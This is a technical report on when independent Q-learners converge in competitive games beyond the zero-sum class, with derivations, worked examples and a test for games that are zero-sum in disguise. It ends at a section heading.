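# Convergence of Q-learning in competitive games beyond the zero-sum class, and when cycles or chaos appear

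## How independent Q-learners are modelled and what a competitive game is

In Q-learning, an agent learns from experience alone how much reward each of its actions brings. It keeps an estimate for every action, called a Q-value. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a little towards the reward it received, and it favours the actions with the highest estimates. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single agent in a fixed environment finds the best policy this way, as long as it keeps trying every action and gradually shrinks its learning steps.

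*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) explains that this guarantee no longer holds once several agents learn side by side. In the simplest arrangement, independent Q-learning, each agent updates value estimates for its own actions from its own rewards, without modelling the other agents. Their behaviour reaches it only as noise in those rewards. Any single-agent algorithm can be used unchanged, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of agents. But the environment now contains other learners, so an action that once earned a high reward may earn a low one after an opponent adapts. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their strategies stay fixed, but not when all the agents are learning at once.

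When several Q-learners play a zero-sum game and every agent keeps exploring, the standard mathematical model of their learning converges to a single equilibrium. No general guarantee exists outside this class of games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Hu and Wellman on a grid game with a unique equilibrium, in which independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. A method that tracks every agent's rewards and computes equilibria from them converged in every trial.

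*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) studies agents that compete for a resource by choosing positions along a line. Three independent Q-learners with a fairly short competitive reach chased one another in persistent oscillations. Agents that followed the gradient of their payoffs did the same, so the cycling in this game is not specific to Q-learning.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

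A normal-form game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions. The players choose simultaneously, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

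When there are many agents, they rarely all interact with each other. In a network game, also called a polymatrix game, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. An agent with three neighbours therefore cannot play rock against one and paper against another in the same round.

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add to zero at every outcome. In a network game, the total over all agents must be zero, so one pair may gain jointly if the rest of the network loses the same amount. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, study the slightly wider class of weighted zero-sum games, in which the payoffs add to zero after each player's payoff is multiplied by a positive weight fixed for that player. For example, if one player's winnings are recorded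 in dollars and the other's equal losses in cents, the payoffs add to zero once the dollar amounts are multiplied by 100.

A zero-sum network game can have a continuum of Nash equilibria that give the same agent different payoffs, so it matters which equilibrium the learners reach. This does not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, which has a single value that each player can guarantee itself.

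### Competition that does not add to zero

In ordinary speech, a competitive game is one in which a player tends to gain at another's expense. This condition is much looser than requiring the payoffs to sum to zero at every outcome, and a game can meet it in several common ways without being zero-sum.

Unequal stakes can make matching pennies a non-constant-sum game. Suppose the matching player wins 9 for two heads and 1 for two tails, while the opponent wins 1 for any mismatch and losers get nothing. The payoffs then total 9 when both players choose heads and 1 otherwise. Games of this kind have long been used as test cases. *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial for the game-solving software Gambit, works through an asymmetric matching pennies game from experiments that Jack Ochs published in 1995, and classes it as non-constant-sum.

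Two sides that fight over a prize may also use up resources in the fight, so their combined payoff depends on how hard they fight. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, use a network version, the Conflict Network game, to test their results on Q-learning where payoff matrices differ from one pair of agents to the next.

In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) observe that agents in practice measure their payoffs with some error, so a game defined as zero-sum may not be zero-sum in the payoffs they measure. An error of 0.01 in one entry of the payoff table is enough to break the exact zero-sum condition. Hussain et al. add that learning can become chaotic after even a slight departure from zero-sum, which is why the exact condition deserves attention.

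The convergence result can still cover a game whose total payoff varies. Some such games are equivalent to zero-sum games, as in the dollars and cents example, and identifying them requires a calculation on the payoff tables.

### From the Q-update to the Q-learning dynamics

Take one agent, and write rᵢ for the expected reward of its action i given the strategies the others are playing at that moment. The agent updates its estimates by

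Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + αrᵢ

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. A repeated normal-form game has no changing states to plan for, so the model omits the term for future value that the full algorithm carries. The update makes Qᵢ a fading average of past rewards. With α = 0.1, a reward from ten rounds back carries about 35% of the weight of the latest one.

The agent turns its Q-values into a mixed strategy x by the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax:

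xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T)

The temperature T is the exploration rate. When T is close to zero, the agent nearly always plays the action with the highest Q-value, and when T is very large, it plays all actions about equally often. Only the size of T relative to the payoffs matters, so T = 0.1 in a game with payoffs of ±1 has the same effect as T = 10 in the same game with payoffs scaled up to ±100.

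These two rules describe separate rounds. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, and Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived equations in continuous time from them, and most of the theory concerns those equations. The derivation is short. Sato and Crutchfield assume that learning is slow compared with play, so that agents go through many rounds before any strategy changes noticeably. Rewards then average out over the opponents' random choices, and the Q-values move smoothly:

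dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ)

Next, take the logarithm of the Boltzmann rule and differentiate it. The denominator contributes an average over all the agent's actions:

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (1/T)(dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt)

The weights xⱼ in the sum keep the probabilities adding up to one. (They are missing from this step in the paper by Leonardos and colleagues, by a misprint that does not affect their result.) Putting the first equation into the second gives

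(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T)[(rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ) − (Qᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼQⱼ)]

The Q-values can now go. By the Boltzmann rule Qᵢ equals T ln xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and the constant cancels in the difference. What remains involves only strategies and rewards:

dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) xᵢ[rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ − T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

The factor α/T in front sets the speed. If it is the same for all agents, rescaling time removes it and gives the usual form of the Q-learning dynamics. If it differs between agents, no single rescaling removes it for all of them, and the factor then changes the paths of play but not the rest points.

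The bracket has two parts. The first, rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ, raises the probability of an action that earns more than the agent's current average. The second, which is multiplied by T, pushes the agent towards random play by raising the probability of rarely played actions, for which ln xᵢ is very negative. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, by Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, describes the outcome as a balance between adaptation and loss of memory. At T = 0 only the first part remains, and the equations become the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, where a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population average.

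In the papers by Sato and his co-authors, α is the rate of memory loss, β is the sensitivity of choice to the Q-values, and the ratio α/β corresponds to T in this report. Their "perfect memory" case, α = 0, is therefore the case without exploration.

The derivation also assumes that the agent updates the values of all its actions at the same rate. Q-learning as usually run updates only the value of the action just played, so its behaviour can differ from what the equations predict, as Bloembergen and colleagues note.

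### Quantal response equilibrium

Play can rest in the interior, with every action in use, only where the bracket is zero for every action. There rᵢ − T ln xᵢ takes the same value for all of an agent's actions, and solving for the probabilities gives

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

for each agent, with rᵢ computed from the others' strategies. A profile that satisfies this for everyone at once is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. Every agent plays the softmax response, at its own T, to what the others are doing. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept to describe human players, who favour better actions without choosing them every time, and they fitted it to data from several experiments.

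Any finite game has at least one QRE when all exploration rates are positive. The QRE approaches uniform random play as T goes to infinity and Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that only some Nash equilibria can be reached in this second limit, and that in generic games the limit selects a unique one. At intermediate T, an agent at a QRE could usually earn somewhat more by exploring less.

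The equations have other rest points, at which an agent gives some action probability zero. These matter little when T is positive, because the Boltzmann rule never produces a probability of exactly zero.

### Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties

A version of rock-paper-scissors studied by Sato and Crutchfield can produce nearly every kind of behaviour discussed in this report. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while a tie gives εx to player X and εy to player Y, both between −1 and 1. Each cell below lists X's payoff first.

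| | Y: rock | Y: scissors | Y: paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: rock | εx, εy | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| X: scissors | −1, 1 | εx, εy | 1, −1 |
| X: paper | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | εx, εy |

Wins and losses always cancel, so the game is zero-sum only when the tie payoffs also cancel (εx + εy = 0). Changing this sum from zero moves the game away from the zero-sum class. Playing each action a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a QRE at every exploration rate, because all three of X's actions earn εx/3 against a uniform opponent, and the softmax of three equal numbers is uniform. Changing T therefore doesn't move this equilibrium, though it may change whether play converges to it.

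A single update illustrates both forces. Let εx = 0.5, α = 0.1 and T = 0.1. X starts with all Q-values at zero, so it plays uniformly. Y plays rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. X's expected reward for rock is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.35, and the same calculation gives −0.15 for scissors and 0.30 for paper. The Q-values become 0.035, −0.015 and 0.030, and the Boltzmann rule turns them into probabilities of 0.391, 0.237 and 0.372. At T = 1 the same Q-values would have given 0.339, 0.323 and 0.338, which is still close to uniform.

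If its rate of change is held fixed over one unit of the original time, the continuous-time equation predicts 0.394, 0.228 and 0.378 for X. These predictions are close, and they get closer as α/T shrinks.

Y updates in the same round. Since X was playing uniformly, all of Y's actions earned the same reward, so rewards alone would leave Y's strategy unchanged. But Y's old Q-values also shrink by a tenth, which moves its probabilities slightly towards uniform play, from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.483, 0.305 and 0.212. Both strategies have now changed, and the rewards X computed for its update are out of date.

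### What it means for play to settle

Repeating such updates many thousands of times can lead to different outcomes. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) observed unique fixed points, multiple fixed points, limit cycles and chaos when players learned in randomly generated games.

A fixed point is a profile of strategies that the dynamics leave unchanged. It is attracting if all trajectories that start close enough stay nearby and converge to it. One should expect learners to find a fixed point only if it is attracting. A limit cycle is an isolated closed path that play follows repeatedly, and a stable one attracts nearby trajectories. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) places such cycles between convergence and chaos, because play never converges but stays regular enough to interpret. The paper traces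 the subject back to 1964, when Lloyd Shapley proved that fictitious play, in which each player responds optimally to the others' past play, fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games.

Chaos is bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Two training runs that begin almost identically eventually follow unrelated paths, so long-range forecasts of the strategies are impossible even though the equations contain no randomness.

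In rock-paper-scissors, a small change in the game can change the dynamics from a limit cycle to chaos. With εx = 0.5 and a small positive rate of memory loss, Sato and Crutchfield found a limit cycle at εy = 0.025 and a chaotic attractor at εy = −0.365, where the game is closer to zero-sum.

Whether Q-learning converges depends on exploration as well as payoffs. Sato and colleagues showed that in a zero-sum game with no exploration (T = 0) and an interior equilibrium, a weighted sum of the agents' distances from equilibrium stays constant. Distance here is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Play that starts away from equilibrium therefore never reaches it. The resulting orbits are not limit cycles, because they don't attract nearby orbits. A slightly different start gives a slightly different orbit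 or, in some cases, such as εx = 0.5 and εy = −0.5, a chaotic one, even though the game is exactly zero-sum.

Much of the confusion about whether learning "converges" arises because many theorems concern the time average of play, meaning the strategies averaged over the whole run, which can converge while play itself does not. Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example with multiplicative weights, an algorithm that plays a softmax of accumulated payoffs and whose continuous-time counterpart is the replicator dynamics. Two such learners played ordinary rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium with a combined KL divergence from it of 0.036. After 2,000 steps, the divergence had risen to 1.2 and the first player's probability of rock had fallen from 0.40 to 0.14, even though the time average was converging to equilibrium.

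Convergence of play itself is called last-iterate convergence. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) treats it as the stronger guarantee and the harder one to obtain, because each player must learn against a changing opponent without averaging away the fluctuations. Practitioners also need it if they intend to stop training and deploy the final strategies. Below, "convergence" means last-iterate convergence unless stated otherwise.

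In some games, an average may be enough for someone who cares only about long-run earnings. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that agents in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors without exploration still earn their equilibrium payoffs on average, however much their play fluctuates. But in the paper's own population game, where agents share an interest in spreading out over common resources, chaotic play gives them lower average payoffs than equilibrium would.

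*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the time average of play converges to an equilibrium and a cost is a convex function of the strategies, then the long-run average cost is at least the cost at equilibrium and can be strictly higher. This is because, with a convex cost, swinging evenly around a point costs at least as much on average as staying there. An operator therefore has to measure costs separately, even when average strategies are close to equilibrium.

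## Checking whether a game is zero-sum in disguise

Leonardos and colleagues proved the main convergence theorem for Q-learning in competitive games. It covers weighted zero-sum network games with any number of agents. If every agent's exploration rate is positive, such a game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and the Q-learning dynamics converge to it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action a positive probability. The exploration rates can differ between agents. A two-player game counts as a network with one link.

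Some games covered by the theorem do not look zero-sum. A player's payoffs can contain parts that don't affect its learning, and removing them sometimes leaves a weighted zero-sum game. The test takes a few lines of arithmetic and is easier to follow after the proof of the theorem, which shows where the zero-sum condition is used.

### Why the dynamics converge

Write xₖ for agent k's current strategy, pₖ for its strategy at a QRE, and wₖ for its weight in the zero-sum condition. The proof measures how far play is from the QRE by a weighted sum of KL divergences:

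V = Σₖ wₖ KL(pₖ‖xₖ), where KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = Σᵢ pₖᵢ ln(pₖᵢ/xₖᵢ)

The aim is to show that V is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that falls along every trajectory until play reaches the equilibrium.

Let rₖ(x) be the list of expected rewards for agent k's actions when the others play x. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Differentiating the divergence and substituting the Q-learning dynamics gives

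d/dt KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = (xₖ − pₖ)·(rₖ(x) − Tₖ ln xₖ)

At the QRE, rₖᵢ(p) − Tₖ ln pₖᵢ is the same number for all of the agent's actions. The entries of xₖ − pₖ add to zero, so (xₖ − pₖ)·(rₖ(p) − Tₖ ln pₖ) = 0. Subtracting this zero from the right-hand side splits it into a payoff term and an exploration term:

d/dt KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = (xₖ − pₖ)·(rₖ(x) − rₖ(p)) − Tₖ(xₖ − pₖ)·(ln xₖ − ln pₖ)

The exploration term lowers the divergence in every game, zero-sum or not. The product (xₖ − pₖ)·(ln xₖ − ln pₖ) multiplies out to KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ), which is positive unless the two strategies are the same.

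The payoff term can have either sign for a single agent, but in a weighted zero-sum network game the weighted sum over all agents is zero. Multiplied out, that sum contains the weighted total payoff at x and the weighted total payoff at p, which are both zero. It also contains, with a minus sign, the cross terms

Σₖ wₖ[xₖ·rₖ(p) + pₖ·rₖ(x)]

To see that these vanish too, consider the profile halfway between x and p, at which every agent plays (xₖ + pₖ)/2. In a network game an agent's rewards are sums over its neighbours, so its rewards at the halfway profile are the average of its rewards at x and at p. The weighted total payoff at the halfway profile is therefore one quarter of the total at x, plus the total at p, plus the cross terms. All three totals are zero, so the cross terms must be zero. (Leonardos and colleagues take a longer route, through a theorem of Cai and co-authors that any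 zero-sum network game can be rewritten so that each pair's payoffs add to a constant.)

Only the exploration terms are left:

dV/dt = −Σₖ wₖTₖ[KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ)]

V falls whenever play is away from p. There cannot be a second QRE, because play that started there would stay there and V would not fall. Dropping the second divergence from the bracket also shows that V shrinks at least as fast as exp(−T_min t), where T_min is the lowest exploration rate in the game.

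The time t in that bound is rescaled so that one round of play lasts α/T. If α/T differs between agents, the proof still works with each weight wₖ in V replaced by wₖTₖ/αₖ, which makes the payoff terms cancel as before. V then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αn) over n rounds, where α is the smallest learning rate. With α = 0.01, V falls by at least 63% every 100 rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the exploration rate, but a very small T can still cause problems because the equations fit the algorithm less well as α/T grows.

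The halfway argument and the theorem both fail when an agent's payoff depends on combinations of other agents' actions. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) gives a three-player zero-sum game in which fictitious play does not converge. The game is built from a two-player game like the one Shapley used, plus a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Adding such a player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game without changing how the original players learn. With more than two players, a zero total therefore does not by itself guarantee convergence, and the payoffs must also split into two-player games.

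### When some agents do not explore

If every exploration rate is zero, the right-hand side of the identity for dV/dt vanishes, so V is conserved. Sato and colleagues showed that this conserved quantity keeps play from reaching an interior equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as Poincaré recurrence. Their proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of each agent's actions. An agent's current strategy doesn't affect how fast its own differences change, so any set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. The conserved quantity keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that when a flow preserves volume and stays bounded, almost every trajectory keeps returning close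 to where it started.

The result covers a family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamics, and it extends to zero-sum network games and to games with each player's payoffs rescaled. In a three-player network version of matching pennies, play circles around a line of equilibria. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares such learning to a mechanical system that conserves energy, with total distance from equilibrium as the energy, and in this analogy exploration acts like friction.

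Recurrent play need not be periodic and can be chaotic, as in some zero-sum versions of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the probability of playing any action that no equilibrium uses falls to zero, and play keeps cycling among the remaining actions. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning each player uses one action.

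What if some agents explore and others don't? Leonardos and colleagues tested this first in an asymmetric version of matching pennies:

| | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: heads | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| Agent 1: tails | 0, 0 | 2, −4 |

Agent 2 always receives minus twice what agent 1 receives, so weights of 1 and 1/2 make the game zero-sum. At the Nash equilibrium, agent 1 plays heads with probability 1/3 and agent 2 with probability 2/3. The paper prints two of agent 2's payoffs with the wrong sign, but the equilibrium it reports matches the table above. Play cycled around this equilibrium when neither agent explored and converged when only agent 2 did.

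The identity for dV/dt shows why one explorer is enough here. V falls whenever agent 2 is away from its equilibrium strategy. Agent 2 can stay at that strategy only if agent 1 is also at equilibrium, because any other play by agent 1 would change agent 2's relative rewards and move agent 2 away.

At the equilibrium they reach, agent 1 does not explore, so it mixes only if agent 2 makes it indifferent. Agent 2 therefore plays heads with probability exactly 2/3, even though it is the one exploring. Its exploration rate, T, instead changes agent 1's probability of heads, which is (4 − T ln 2)/12 for this game by a formula in the paper. This probability is 0.276 at T = 1 and reaches zero at T ≈ 5.8. Above that value, agent 1 always plays tails, and agent 2 moves towards uniform play as T increases.

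One explorer was also enough in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but not in a longer network. Leonardos and colleagues placed seven agents in a line. Each agent gains 1 for matching the next agent and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 1 for differing from the previous agent and loses 1 otherwise. A fixed player before the first agent always plays heads, and another after the last always plays tails. In every Nash equilibrium, the odd-numbered agents play tails. The even-numbered agents then get zero whatever they do, so any mixture is a best response.

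The researchers ran this game 100 times under each of three exploration profiles. Without exploration, the odd agents always ended at tails, and the even agents ended at a different mixture every time. When only agents 1, 2 and 3 explored, those three settled, but agents 4 and 6 still reached no unique outcome. When all seven explored, every run led to the same QRE. This is consistent with the identity, because an agent with T = 0 contributes nothing to the fall in V, so V can stop falling while that agent is still away from p.

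In the three-agent version, agents 1 and 3 share a total of 2, and agent 2's mixture decides how they split it. In runs where all the agents explored and then gradually stopped, agent 2's mixture ended near 1/2 and the split was close to even. So in a network, it is safer to give every agent some exploration than to rely on a few agents exploring.

### The test for two players

A two-player game can be written as two payoff tables, A for the first player and B for the second. In both, the rows are the first player's actions and the columns are the second player's.

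The first player's incentives depend on comparisons between rows within the same column. Adding 100 to every entry in one column of A changes none of these comparisons, because the player gets the extra 100 whenever the opponent picks that column, whichever row the player chooses. In the Q-learning dynamics, the addition raises each reward rᵢ and the average reward by the same amount, so it drops out of the difference between them. For the same reason, adding a number to every entry in one row of B doesn't change the second player's incentives. Neither change alters the trajectories of play or the equilibria.

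A game is zero-sum in disguise if, for some positive weight w, every entry of A + wB is the sum of a number that depends only on the row and a number that depends only on the column. Subtracting the column numbers from A, and the row numbers divided by w from B, leaves a weighted zero-sum game.

For any two rows and two columns of a payoff table, the cross-difference is the top-left entry minus the top-right and bottom-left entries, plus the bottom-right one. A number added to every entry in a row or column cancels in this calculation. The game is zero-sum in disguise if every cross-difference of A equals −w times the corresponding cross-difference of B, with the same positive w throughout. Only the cross-differences that involve both the first row and the first column need to be checked.

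In the matching pennies game with unequal stakes (9 or 1 for a match, 1 for a mismatch), the cross-difference of A is 9 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 10, and that of B is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The game passes with w = 5:

| A + 5B | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9 | 5 |
| Tails | 5 | 1 |

The bottom row is the top row minus 4, as required, so the Q-learning dynamics converge in this game for any positive exploration rates, even though the players' total payoff varies. The game also isn't strictly competitive in the usual sense, which requires that one player gain whenever the other loses. If both players switch from heads to tails, the first loses 8 and the second gains nothing.

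A two-by-two game has one cross-difference per player, so it passes the test whenever the two cross-differences have opposite signs. Every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed meets this condition. Competitive games that fail the test occur only among larger games or games on networks.

Games with more actions have more ratios to match. *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives an algorithm that decides whether a two-player game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and, if so, computes that zero-sum game. Its running time is linear in the size of the game, so the number of actions is unlikely to be an obstacle.

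Rescaling a player's payoffs to make the game look zero-sum changes the QRE unless that player's exploration rate is multiplied by the same factor. The theorem allows for weights, so it is simpler to leave the payoffs alone. Also, the terms that drop out of the learning dynamics still affect the players' payoffs. In the example above, play converges as in a zero-sum game, but the players' combined payoff depends on where it converges.

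### A three-action family with one hidden zero-sum game

The following family of games depends on a number β between −1 and 1. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 1 | 1, −β | 0, 1 | β, 0 |
| First: 2 | β, 0 | 1, −β | 0, 1 |
| First: 3 | 0, 1 | β, 0 | 1, −β |

The first player wants to match the second, and the second wants to be one step ahead of the first, where action 1 comes after action 3. When β is positive, the first player is also rewarded for being one step ahead, and the second is penalised when the actions match. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (Sparrow, van Strien and Harris, 2007) introduced this family of games to generalise Shapley's example, which is the case β = 0.

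Uniform play is an equilibrium for every β because, against a uniform opponent, each of the first player's actions earns (1 + β)/3 and each of the second player's earns (1 − β)/3. Uniform play is therefore also a QRE at every exploration rate, as in rock-paper-scissors, and it only remains to determine whether learners reach it.

To apply the test, compute A + wB. Its rows all contain the same three numbers in shifted order:

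1 − wβ, w, β

All the rows of this table have the same total, and so do all the columns. If its entries are row numbers plus column numbers, then the row numbers must all be equal, and so must the column numbers, which makes every entry of the table the same. The game passes only if

1 − wβ = w = β

The second equality gives w = β, and the first then becomes β² + β = 1. The only solution between −1 and 1 is β = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

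At this value, A + βB equals β in every cell, so the theorem applies and the Q-learning dynamics converge to uniform play from every interior starting point, for any positive exploration rates. The link to a zero-sum game is not obvious from the table, because the sum of the two payoffs varies between cells, taking values of about 0.382, 0.618 or 1. Sparrow and colleagues point out this equivalence to a zero-sum game, which a referee had noticed, and use it to explain why fictitious play also converges at this value.

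The test fails for every other β. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but learning will not necessarily cycle. Its behaviour depends on β and on how much the agents explore.

The same calculation applies to the rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs for ties, where the three numbers are εx + wεy, 1 − w and w − 1. They are equal only if w = 1 and εx + εy = 0, and such a game is already zero-sum as written, so no game in this family is zero-sum in disguise.

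### Networks and conflicts over prizes

In a network game, every link must pass the two-player test, and each agent must have the same weight on all of its links. If one link requires agent 2's weight to be twice agent 1's, the weights on the other links must be consistent with that ratio.

On a network without loops, consistent weights always exist, because one can set the first agent's weight to 1 and work outwards along the links, reaching each agent only once. In a network with loops, the ratios around each loop must multiply to exactly 1, so that going around the loop gives the starting agent its original weight.

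Conflict networks are a useful case, because they include many standard models of costly competition: contests in which effort raises the chance of winning, all-pay auctions, and Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide forces among battlefields. In the definition of Ewerhart and Valkanova, player i's payoff from its contest with player j is

vᵢⱼpᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is the value of the prize to player i, pᵢⱼ is player i's chance of winning, which depends on both players' actions, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of player i's action. The two players' chances of winning add to 1.

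Any single contest of this kind is zero-sum in disguise. The cost depends on one player's action only, so it vanishes from the cross-differences, and what remains is vᵢⱼ times a cross-difference of pᵢⱼ for one player and −vⱼᵢ times the same number for the other. The weights must therefore satisfy

wᵢvᵢⱼ = wⱼvⱼᵢ

on every link. Ewerhart and Valkanova proved that fictitious play converges in two cases: when the two players in each contest value its prize equally, and when the network has no loops. Weights exist in both cases, so the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues gives convergence of the Q-learning dynamics too, as long as every agent explores.

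A third case is common in applications. Suppose that each player has a single prize value vᵢ for all its contests, but different players have different values. The weights wᵢ = 1/vᵢ then satisfy the condition on every link, whatever the shape of the network. One can confirm this directly. Dividing each player's payoff by its own prize value and adding up the two sides of a contest gives

1 − cᵢⱼ/vᵢ − cⱼᵢ/vⱼ

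Adding (vᵢ/vⱼ)cⱼᵢ to player i's payoff and (vⱼ/vᵢ)cᵢⱼ to player j's makes the weighted total 1 in every cell. Neither addition affects learning, because each depends only on the opponent's action. Subtracting half of each player's prize value from its payoff then brings the weighted total to zero. In effect, each player's spending goes to its rival as a subsidy instead of being lost. The rival can't control the amount, so its incentives don't change.

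The general condition is that multiplying the prize values around any loop gives the same product in both directions. For three players, this means v₁₂v₂₃v₃₁ = v₂₁v₃₂v₁₃.

Ewerhart and Valkanova also show what can happen when the condition fails. Three players form a triangle, and each values its contest with the next player at 6 and its contest with the previous player at 3. Multiplying the valuations around the triangle gives 216 in one direction and 27 in the other, so no suitable weights exist. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose low effort, but fictitious play can cycle forever, with the players taking turns at high effort. Fictitious play can therefore fail to converge in a network even when it converges in each contest separately. This does not prove that Q-learners would cycle in the same game.

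Hussain and colleagues ran Q-learning on a triangle of this kind, using payoff tables that fail the test. On each link the cross-differences are −5.6 for one player and 4.8 for the other, so each player's weight would have to be 7/6 of the previous player's. Going once around the triangle multiplies the weight by (7/6)³ ≈ 1.59 instead of 1. The theorem therefore does not cover this game, and their finding that Q-learning does not always reach a QRE in it does not contradict the theorem. They describe the game as a conflict network with one prize value per player and treat it as outside the zero-sum class because the values differ. That reason is not sufficient, since the weights 1/vᵢ would make the game they describe zero-sum.

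## Bounding where learning ends up in a game close to zero-sum

Some games are almost zero-sum, for instance because one payoff was measured with a small error. Hussain and colleagues proved that in such a game the Q-learning dynamics end up in a region around the QRE of a nearby zero-sum game, from any interior starting point. The region shrinks as the two games get closer and as the agents explore more. Within the region, play may settle, keep cycling or move chaotically.

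### Measuring the distance between two games

When one agent switches strategy and the others keep theirs fixed, its payoff changes by some amount in each of the two games. The distance δ between the games is the largest difference between these two amounts, over all agents, all switches and all strategies of the others.

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo introduced this measure in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) to study potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gains from deviating. They compare these gains instead of payoffs, so the parts of the payoffs that don't affect incentives add nothing to the distance.

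In a two-player game, the distance to the zero-sum class is at most half the gap between the highest and lowest cell totals, where a cell's total is the sum of the two players' payoffs. Subtracting half of each cell's total from both payoffs in that cell gives a zero-sum game and changes no gain from deviating by more than this bound. Changing one payoff in a zero-sum game by 0.01 therefore leaves it within 0.005 of the zero-sum class. In rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs εx and εy, the distance is at most |εx + εy|/2.

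### The bound and its proof

Let N be the number of agents, T the lowest exploration rate among them, and p the QRE of a zero-sum network game at distance δ from the actual game. In the long run,

Σₖ KL(pₖ‖xₖ) ≤ Nδ/T

The proof adds one error term to the KL identity that Leonardos and colleagues used for zero-sum games. Write V for the sum on the left, rₖ(x) for agent k's rewards in the actual game and zₖ(x) for its rewards in the zero-sum game. As before, agent k's divergence changes at the rate

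(xₖ − pₖ)·(rₖ(x) − Tₖ ln xₖ)

Replacing rₖ(x) with zₖ(x) changes this rate by (xₖ − pₖ)·(rₖ(x) − zₖ(x)). That is the difference between the two games in what agent k gains by switching from pₖ to xₖ, so it is at most δ. With zₖ in place, the payoff terms cancel across agents as before, which leaves

dV/dt ≤ Nδ − Σₖ Tₖ[KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ)]

Dropping the second divergence gives dV/dt ≤ Nδ − TV, so V falls whenever it is above Nδ/T, and any excess over that level shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Tt). The proof bounds the limit superior of V, the highest level to which V keeps returning. The paper writes this result as a limit of V, but V might not have a limit if play cycles.

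The inequality holds at each moment separately, so the payoffs may change during learning, provided the game always stays within δ of the same zero-sum game. The actual game may have several QREs, and all of them must lie in the region, because play that starts at a QRE stays there.

*Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for two players using a discrete algorithm instead of the equations. Each agent updates only the Q-value of the action it just played. It divides its learning step by the probability of that action, so all its Q-values move at the same average rate, and the steps shrink over time. The agents' time-averaged play then ends up near equilibrium. The remaining error, measured in payoffs, scales with the largest total payoff in any cell and vanishes when the game is exactly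 zero-sum.

### Play can keep moving inside the region

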